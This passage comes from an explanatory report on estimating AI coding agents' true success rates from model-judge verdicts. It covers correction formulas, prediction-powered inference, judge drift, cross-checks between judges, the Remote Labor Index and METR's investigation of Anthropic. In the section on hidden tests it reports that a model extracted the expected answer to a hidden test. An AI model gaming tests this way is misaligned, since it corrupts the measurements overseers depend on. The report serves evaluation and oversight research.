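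This judge would report a success rate of 100%. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for data in which one label is much more common than the other, and anyone testing a session judge should use it. Even so, a judge that is good enough to replace an annotator may still get the success rate wrong. One person's random errors partly cancel out over thousands of sessions, but a judge's errors don't if they are always in the same direction.

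### The correction formula

If the audit covers the same sessions as the reported rate, the scaled-up table already gives the true rate, and no further formula is necessary. The difficulty comes the following month, with 10,000 new sessions and no new labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the company can work back from the new reported rate to the true one:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

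Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The audited judge had a sensitivity of 93.4% and a specificity of 71.6%, so a reported success rate of 76% becomes (0.76 + 0.716 − 1) / (0.934 + 0.716 − 1), or 73%, as in the table. If the judge reported 48% for another agent, the true rate would be about 30%.

The audit found that 10% of passes are false, but this share doesn't carry over to agents with different success rates. If an agent truly succeeds 30% of the time, 41% of its passes would be false under a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity, because the agent has many more failures that could be wrongly passed. A company that subtracts a tenth from every reported rate will therefore overstate the success of its weakest agents the most.

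The smaller the denominator, the less reliable the correction. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.8 for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so with the second judge each point of change in the reported rate corresponds to 1.25 points of change in the true rate. For the lenient group of judges in the AICET study, with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, the denominator is only 0.21, and each reported point corresponds to nearly five. A sampling error of 2 points in the reported rate would then become almost 10 points in the corrected rate, so the correction is of little use for a judge that passes nearly everything.

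The correction formula sometimes gives an impossible result. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reports a success rate of 5%, the formula gives a true rate of about −6%. This judge wrongly passes 10% of failures, so its reported rate should never be much below 10%, even if every session failed. Sampling error can cause this, but if the number of sessions is large, the more likely reason is that the judge's error rates were measured on sessions unlike these.

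The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and an honest interval has to include their uncertainty. If *t* is the corrected rate, an approximate formula is

variance of t = [V(reported) + t² × V(sensitivity) + (1 − t)² × V(specificity)] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where V is the variance of each estimate, and the margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the result.

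Suppose a judge reports a 76% success rate on 1,000 sessions. The margin from sampling error alone is about 2.6 points, which gives an interval of about 73% to 79%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, as estimated from an audit of 200 true successes and 200 true failures, the corrected rate is 82.5%, which is outside that interval, and its margin is about 5.5 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the audit, so scoring another 100,000 sessions would only reduce the margin to about 4.4 points.

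### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets by without a separate sensitivity and specificity. Calderon and colleagues list their work among several proposals for correcting estimates that rely on model labels. The method takes the judge's success rate on all the sessions, then adds the average difference between people and judge on a random sample that people have labelled:

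estimate = judge's rate on all sessions + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge passes 76% of 10,000 sessions, and people label a random sample of 400. The judge passed 304 of the 400, but 30 of these passes were false, and it failed 18 sessions that had succeeded. The people therefore pass 292, or 73%, which is 3 points below the judge's 76% on the same sample. Subtracting those 3 points from the judge's rate on all 10,000 sessions gives a corrected estimate of 73%.

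Here the people's labels alone would also have given 73%, but with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Adding the judge's verdicts on the other sessions narrows the margin to about 3.5 points. This works because the differences between the labels and the judge's verdicts vary less than the labels themselves, so their average is steadier. Each label is either 0 or 1, while the difference is 0 in the 352 sessions where people and judge agree and +1 or −1 in only 48.

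The gain is modest in this example. Reaching a margin of 3.5 points with labels alone would take about 620 labelled sessions, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts replaced about 220 human labels. A judge that erred on 4% of sessions instead of 12% would replace nearly 1,300. A judge that erred on 40% would widen the margin to about 6 points, and the company would do better to ignore it. Later versions of the method give the judge's verdicts a weight estimated from the labelled sample, which shrinks towards zero if the judge is useless.

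An AI judge can score a million sessions overnight, but how much its verdicts improve an estimate of the true success rate depends on how often it agrees with human auditors. After a certain point, more verdicts don't improve the estimate.

Prediction-powered inference works even when the judge's errors are large or change from month to month, provided that the human labels are correct and the labelled sessions are a random sample of those the rate covers. An audit of routine sessions therefore can't correct a rate for open-ended ones. If the labellers share the judge's mistakes, the measured difference between their labels and the judge's will be too small, and the corrected rate will keep most of the error. Its margin of error will still be narrow, which can make the estimate look more accurate than it is.

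### What judge error does to a trend

Anthropic's chart shows the reported success rate rising from about 26% to 76%. How to interpret that rise depends on whether the judge's error rates stayed the same. All error rates below are hypothetical, because Anthropic hasn't published any for this judge.

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% throughout, the formula corrects 26% to (0.26 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 20%, and 76% to (0.76 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 82.5%. The true rise would be 62.5 points, so the chart's 50-point rise would understate the improvement.

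Now suppose the judge's specificity fell over the six months while its sensitivity stayed at 90%. The starting point is still 20%.

| Specificity at the end | True rate at the end | True rise |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5% | 62.5 points |
| 70% | 77% | 57 points |
| 50% | 65% | 45 points |
| 40% | 53% | 33 points |
| 27.5% | 20% | none |

As specificity falls, the real improvement shrinks slowly at first and then quickly. Specificity could drop to about 57% before the reported 50-point rise overstated the real one, but a further fall to 27.5% would mean there was no improvement at all. The rise is very unlikely to be entirely illusory, because the judge would have had to go from passing 10% of failures to passing 72.5% of them in half a year. A fall to 50% specificity is more plausible.

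Specificity can fall even if the judge stays the same. When an agent learns to check its own work, the failures that remain are mainly ones the judge will miss. In the invented example with a shared misconception, this raised the share of failures that the judge missed from 50% to 82%. Users who stop opening files also stop making the complaints that help a judge detect failures, and newer agents may describe unfinished work more convincingly.

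The true success rate is more uncertain at the end of the chart than at the start. If the judge passes successes at least as often as failures, a reported rate of 26% means it passed at most about 26% of failures, so its specificity at the start was at least about 74%. If it also recognised 90% of successes, the true rate at the start was at most 29%. At the end, where the judge reported 76%, the same sensitivity would allow a true rate as high as 84%, or far lower if the judge has become lenient. An audit of the newest agent would therefore be much more useful than one of the oldest.

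Replacing the judge can change the reported success rate even when the agent has not changed. Suppose an agent truly succeeds half the time, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity gives a rate of 50%. A new judge that correctly labels 95% of successes but only 80% of failures would give 57.5% for the same sessions. On a chart, the increase would look like an improvement in the agent. A company can avoid this by keeping the same version of the judge and its prompt for the whole series. If the company has to change either one, it can rescore the stored transcripts from earlier months with the new version and redraw the line.

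In practice audits are small and occasional, and using the same judge throughout keeps results from the months between them comparable. It also makes the audits easier to interpret, because any change in the judge's error rates must then come from the agents, their users or the tasks. A company that audited every agent thoroughly could change judges freely, since each audit would measure the current judge's errors.

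The human standard also has to stay fixed. Labellers may grow stricter as they get used to better agents, and fail work in May that they would have accepted in November. To guard against this, the auditor can mix sessions from old and new agents in one batch and hide the dates and model names.

Measuring a trend requires a fixed judge and a fresh audit for each new agent. Auditing once and applying the same error rates to every agent takes less work, but it misses any change in the judge's errors. With the 90% judge, 1,000 scored sessions for each of two agents, and one shared audit of 200 true successes and 200 true failures, the 62.5-point rise has a margin of about 6.6 points. A separate audit of the same size for each agent widens the margin to about 7.8 points, because two sets of estimates add more noise. The shared audit gives a narrower margin only because its formula assumes that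 the judge's error rates are the same for both agents. If specificity had fallen to 50% for the second agent, the true rise would be 45 points, far outside that narrower margin.

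## Independent graders: other models, running the code and outside evaluators

A full human audit is expensive, so a developer that doubts its judge will probably try a cheaper check by another grader first. The value of that check depends on the grader's independence, which has three parts.

A grader has separate errors if it makes mistakes on different sessions from the agent and the first judge. It has separate information if it uses evidence that didn't come through the agent, such as the number of invoices in the database. It has separate interests if the people who run it, pay for it and control what it publishes gain nothing from a high success rate.

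Using another company's model as the grader does not remove the developer's interest in the result. If Anthropic had a GPT model score Claude Code, Anthropic would still write the prompt, set the pass mark and decide whether to publish.

| Grader | Separate errors | Separate information | Separate interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-family model reading transcripts | Low | Low | None if the developer runs it |
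| Another developer's model reading transcripts | Partial | Low | None if the agent's developer runs it |
| Panel of models reading transcripts | Partial | Low | None if the agent's developer runs it |
| Hidden tests | High if the tester hasn't seen the agent's code | High | Depends on who writes them |
| Re-running the work | High for whatever the run measures | High | Depends on who runs it |
| Reverts and incidents | High | High, but late | Partial, because the developer keeps the records |
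| Experts grading finished work | Fairly high | High if they open the files | High if the developer doesn't choose or pay them |
| Outside organisation with internal access | Depends on what it checks | Depends on what the developer shows it | Fairly high, but the developer may control access and redactions |

### A second judge from another developer

To run a cross-check, the developer gives the second judge the same transcripts and rubric but not the first judge's verdicts. The developer then compares how the two judges rank the sessions and how high their scores are overall. A success rate depends heavily on how high the scores are. Two judges could rank 1,000 sessions identically while one passes 760 and the other 600.

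When two judges give opposite verdicts on a session, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of sessions, at least one judge must therefore have an error rate of 10% or more. Even if they rarely disagree, both could have high error rates, because they can be wrong on the same sessions.

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) reports a small cross-check of this kind. Six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each built the same task-management program 15 times from specifications in five formats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all 90 results on a scale of 1 to 10. GPT-5 then rescored 30 of them, one for each combination of model and format, and 28 of its replies were usable.

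| | Sonnet 4.6 average | GPT-5 average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the architecture | 6.53 | 7.03 | 0.51 |
| Completeness | 7.37 | 7.70 | 0.60 |
| Code quality | 7.60 | 7.17 | 0.52 |
| Obeys the stated rules | 6.50 | 7.77 | 0.37 |
| Overall | 7.00 | 7.42 | 0.47 |

Canedo summarises the correlations as 0.47 to 0.60, which leaves out the 0.37, and attributes the difference in level to GPT-5 being more lenient.

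The GPT-5 averages also seem to contain a mistake. Canedo gives separate averages for each developer's agents, which cover only the 28 usable replies and combine to 7.94 overall. Dividing the same total by 30 gives 7.41, almost exactly the published 7.42, so the table probably counts the two unusable replies as zeros. Without those zeros, GPT-5 scored about 0.9 points higher than Sonnet instead of 0.42, and it no longer appears strict on code quality. If the correlations also include the zeros, they are probably too low.

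With 28 trials, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the judges may barely agree or may agree quite well. The six agents also varied widely in ability, which tends to raise the correlation. Two judges could both score Sonnet's programs above Gemini's and still disagree about which of Sonnet's programs are good, and one agent's success rate depends on that harder distinction. The sample gives better evidence that the judges' average scores differ, since GPT-5 scored all three developers' agents higher on average, but it can't show which judge's average is right.

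Canedo also concludes that neither judge favoured its own family, because GPT-5 gave every family higher scores than Sonnet did. But the gap was 0.67 points for Claude agents, compared with 1.00 for OpenAI agents and 1.08 for Google agents. The smaller gap for Claude could come from a mild bias towards Claude in the Sonnet judge. It could also come from a ceiling effect, because Sonnet had already given the Claude agents the highest scores, which left GPT-5 less room to go higher. Eight to ten trials per family are too few to establish or rule out a bias of a third of a point.

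### When a panel helps

If three judges are each right on 80% of sessions and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right on about 90%. This gain depends on the judges being about equally good. If one judge is right on 90% of sessions and the other two on 70%, the majority vote is right on only 87%, so the developer would do better to use the best judge alone.

A majority vote can also make a lenient panel worse. If each of three judges catches 40% of failed sessions and they err independently, at least two of them will flag only about 35% of the failures. If each catches 80%, the majority will catch about 90%. Before using a majority vote, a developer therefore needs to know how often the judges catch failures, which can't be determined from their overall accuracy alone.

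A panel of lenient judges does better if a single objection is enough to fail a session, though this rule also fails more good sessions. Under any rule, combining real judges helps less than combining independent ones would, because leading models from different developers make many of the same errors.

An auditor can also use a panel to choose what people review, by sending them the decisions on which the judges disagree. The auditor still needs people to check a random sample of the unanimous decisions, since those contain the errors that all the judges share.

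### A strong judge from the family or a weaker one from outside

The best argument for a same-family judge is that it may understand the work better. A weak judge guesses when it can't follow the code, and it may reject a good solution it doesn't recognise. In *GAUGE*, Claude Opus 4.8's ranking of the agents was closer to their real results than GPT-5.5's, even though Claude agents were among them. A developer can also audit a same-family judge to measure its errors and correct for them.

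A weaker judge from outside the agent's model family can catch failures that a judge from the same family is likely to miss. Suppose 300 sessions fail, 200 through slips and 100 through a misconception that the agent's family shares. A family judge that catches 90% of slips and 10% of misconceptions finds 190 failures, while an outside judge that catches 60% of each finds 180. At these rates, the outside judge finds more failures once misconceptions cause more than three eighths of them. Misconceptions may reach that share as agents get better at fixing their own slips before they finish.

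Using both judges is better than choosing one. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, together they flag 256 of the 300 failures, though they also flag more good sessions. People can then check the sessions on which the judges disagree. The weaker judge can help even if it isn't accurate enough to produce a success rate by itself.

Using another developer's model as the judge involves no trade-off if that model is just as strong. But Anthropic would have an obvious reason not to send transcripts of its internal research to a competitor. It could keep the transcripts private by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model may be a weaker judge.

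### Checks that don't rest on a model's opinion

A hidden test checks the agent's result using a test the agent hasn't seen. For the invoice session, a tester who has read only the developer's request could fill a database with 60 invoices, click the button and count the rows. This might take an hour of skilled work, and the test would be useless for the next session, which asks for something else. The tester could also misread the request. The agent must also have no way to get at the test, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted the expected answer to a hidden test.

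Even a simple program can detect differences that barely affect a judge's score. Canedo's specification listed 25 routes, the addresses at which the finished application had to accept requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented only a third of them when given one specification format and all of them when given another. The average overall score Sonnet gave these results rose only from 6.50 to 6.67.

Automatic checks also miss faults that their author didn't think to look for. In three extra trials, Canedo gave Sonnet the required features but no architecture. None of the resulting programs had an event bus, the component through which all the services were supposed to communicate. The automatic check still gave them an average of 96.8% for following the architecture, while the judge gave them 3 out of 10.

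Re-running the work means restoring the project to its state at the end of the session and trying it. The agent's developer must have saved the code, the versions of the software it depended on and some realistic data. Testing an export button this way takes little effort if the system saves everything automatically. Repeating the test for the engineer whose tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing would be very expensive, because it would need much of the same computing cluster. Open-ended work is therefore often the hardest both to judge and to run again.

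Later events can reveal faults that weren't visible when the session ended. Someone may revert (undo) the commit, rewrite the function, or trace a customer's complaint back to it. Reverts are easy to count because the project's history records them, but tracing a complaint to one session takes an engineer's time. A developer that counts reverts within 90 days can't score its May sessions until August. It also has to give every month's sessions the same 90 days. Otherwise, the newest agent could look best only because its faults have had less time to appear.

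A low number of reverts doesn't prove that the code is good. Bad code may stay in place because nobody uses it, and people also revert good code when plans change. Reverts would be most useful for comparing commits the judge rated as successes with commits it rated as failures. If people revert both equally often, the judge's verdicts are a poor predictor of whether code lasts.

### People who grade finished work

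The Remote Labor Index uses human graders to measure how often AI agents can complete freelance projects, including 3D design, architecture, animation, data analysis and web apps. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations. Each project has a client's brief, input files and a finished version by a paid professional. The graders compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

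According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent reached 2.5% when the index came out. Since then, Claude Fable 5 has reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 has reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 has reached 6.3%.

The Center also built an automated judge, an agent that opens both versions in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its pass mark so that its combined rate for four earlier models matched the human one. They then used it on two newer models:

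| | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it more than doubled the newer models' success rates compared with human grading. Even if it passed every project that people accepted, it must also have passed at least 11% of Opus 4.8's failures and 12% of GPT-5.5's. For the earlier models, it can't have passed more than about 3% of the failures. Its specificity was therefore lower for the newer agents, although neither the judge nor its pass mark had changed. This is direct evidence that a developer can't safely rely on an audit of a judge on older agents when using it to grade a new one.

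A judge can have access to separate information but be unable to use it reliably. For example, GPT-5.5 delivered a bathroom design with an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice how crude the model is. The Center says today's agents are still weak at operating 3D software, so a judge built from one has the same weakness as the agent it grades.

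In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both agent-written papers. These authors were well placed to spot weak research because they had worked on the same questions, though they may also have preferred their own approach. Two cases are also too few to estimate a success rate.

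None of these results can be compared with the 76% for Claude Code, because the tasks, standards and graders all differ. A freelance project has to match a professional's finished work, and a research paper has to satisfy a demanding reader, while a session has to meet one user's goal, which may be much smaller. A 15.8% automation rate therefore doesn't show that 76% is too high.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

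METR is independent of Anthropic in ways that a second model run by Anthropic can't be. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published its findings on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

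METR's public account doesn't show that it examined any model-judged session success rates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of the data it could use, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing use, staff surveys, lines of code, pull requests and about 15 interviews. The summary doesn't mention session transcripts or judged success rates. Anthropic redacted the detailed list, so METR may have seen them, but the public account gives no basis for treating the investigation as an audit of the 76%.

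The benchmark index couldn't replace such an audit. Infobae reports that METR itself cautions that the index covers easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement. The 76% figure comes from open-ended problems, which are usually much harder to verify.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR also considered these estimates very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little effort and partly because one person's speedup doesn't carry over to the whole company. An engineer's impression of how often Claude Code succeeds would be weak evidence for similar reasons.

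METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But it depends on AI companies for access. METR acknowledges in *Featured Research* that companies including Anthropic provide access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its research and engineering.

This hasn't stopped METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from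 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic's control over publication is the greater limit on METR's independence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Keeping training methods secret is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment for much of the evidence, as it relies on Anthropic's for the June chart.

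Companies had even more control over an earlier project, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, because any participant could withdraw partway through for any reason. If companies withdraw when their results look bad, the published assessments will look better than the full set would have.

### Embedded evaluators and access to sessions

In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company and can see its internal data. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. McCandlish says METR's investigation began well before Anthropic's commitment and is separate from it, but he considers the investigation a good example of why evaluators are useful.

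Whether embedded evaluators improve the evidence on session success depends on what they are allowed to examine. If they monitor only the three measures Anthropic published in September, they could do so thoroughly without checking the 76% success figure.

Proposals for better reporting have a similar gap. METR has published technical questions that developers could answer about the risks of their models, and McCandlish says Anthropic will release its own analysis of its pace of progress. Thezvi wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic so that lawmakers can read METR's full report. That would give them the redacted evidence but not an audit of the sessions, because nobody has carried one out.

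An outside auditor of session success would need:

- the complete list of sessions behind each point on the chart, with the task tier, agent version and judge's verdict, so that the auditor draws the sample and not the company
- the full transcripts, and each project as it stood when the session ended, with computers on which to run it
- the judge's model version and prompt, so that the auditor can rescore old sessions or try another judge
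- permission to question the engineers and to follow the code through later reverts and incidents
- an agreement, made before the audit starts, that the auditor may publish the counts for each tier whatever they turn out to be

Some of this material is more sensitive than benchmark scores, since the transcripts may contain unreleased research and Anthropic's own code. But the auditor could read it on Anthropic's computers and take away only the counts. Anthropic would then have to give up control over whether those counts are published. It kept that control over much of the evidence in METR's investigation.
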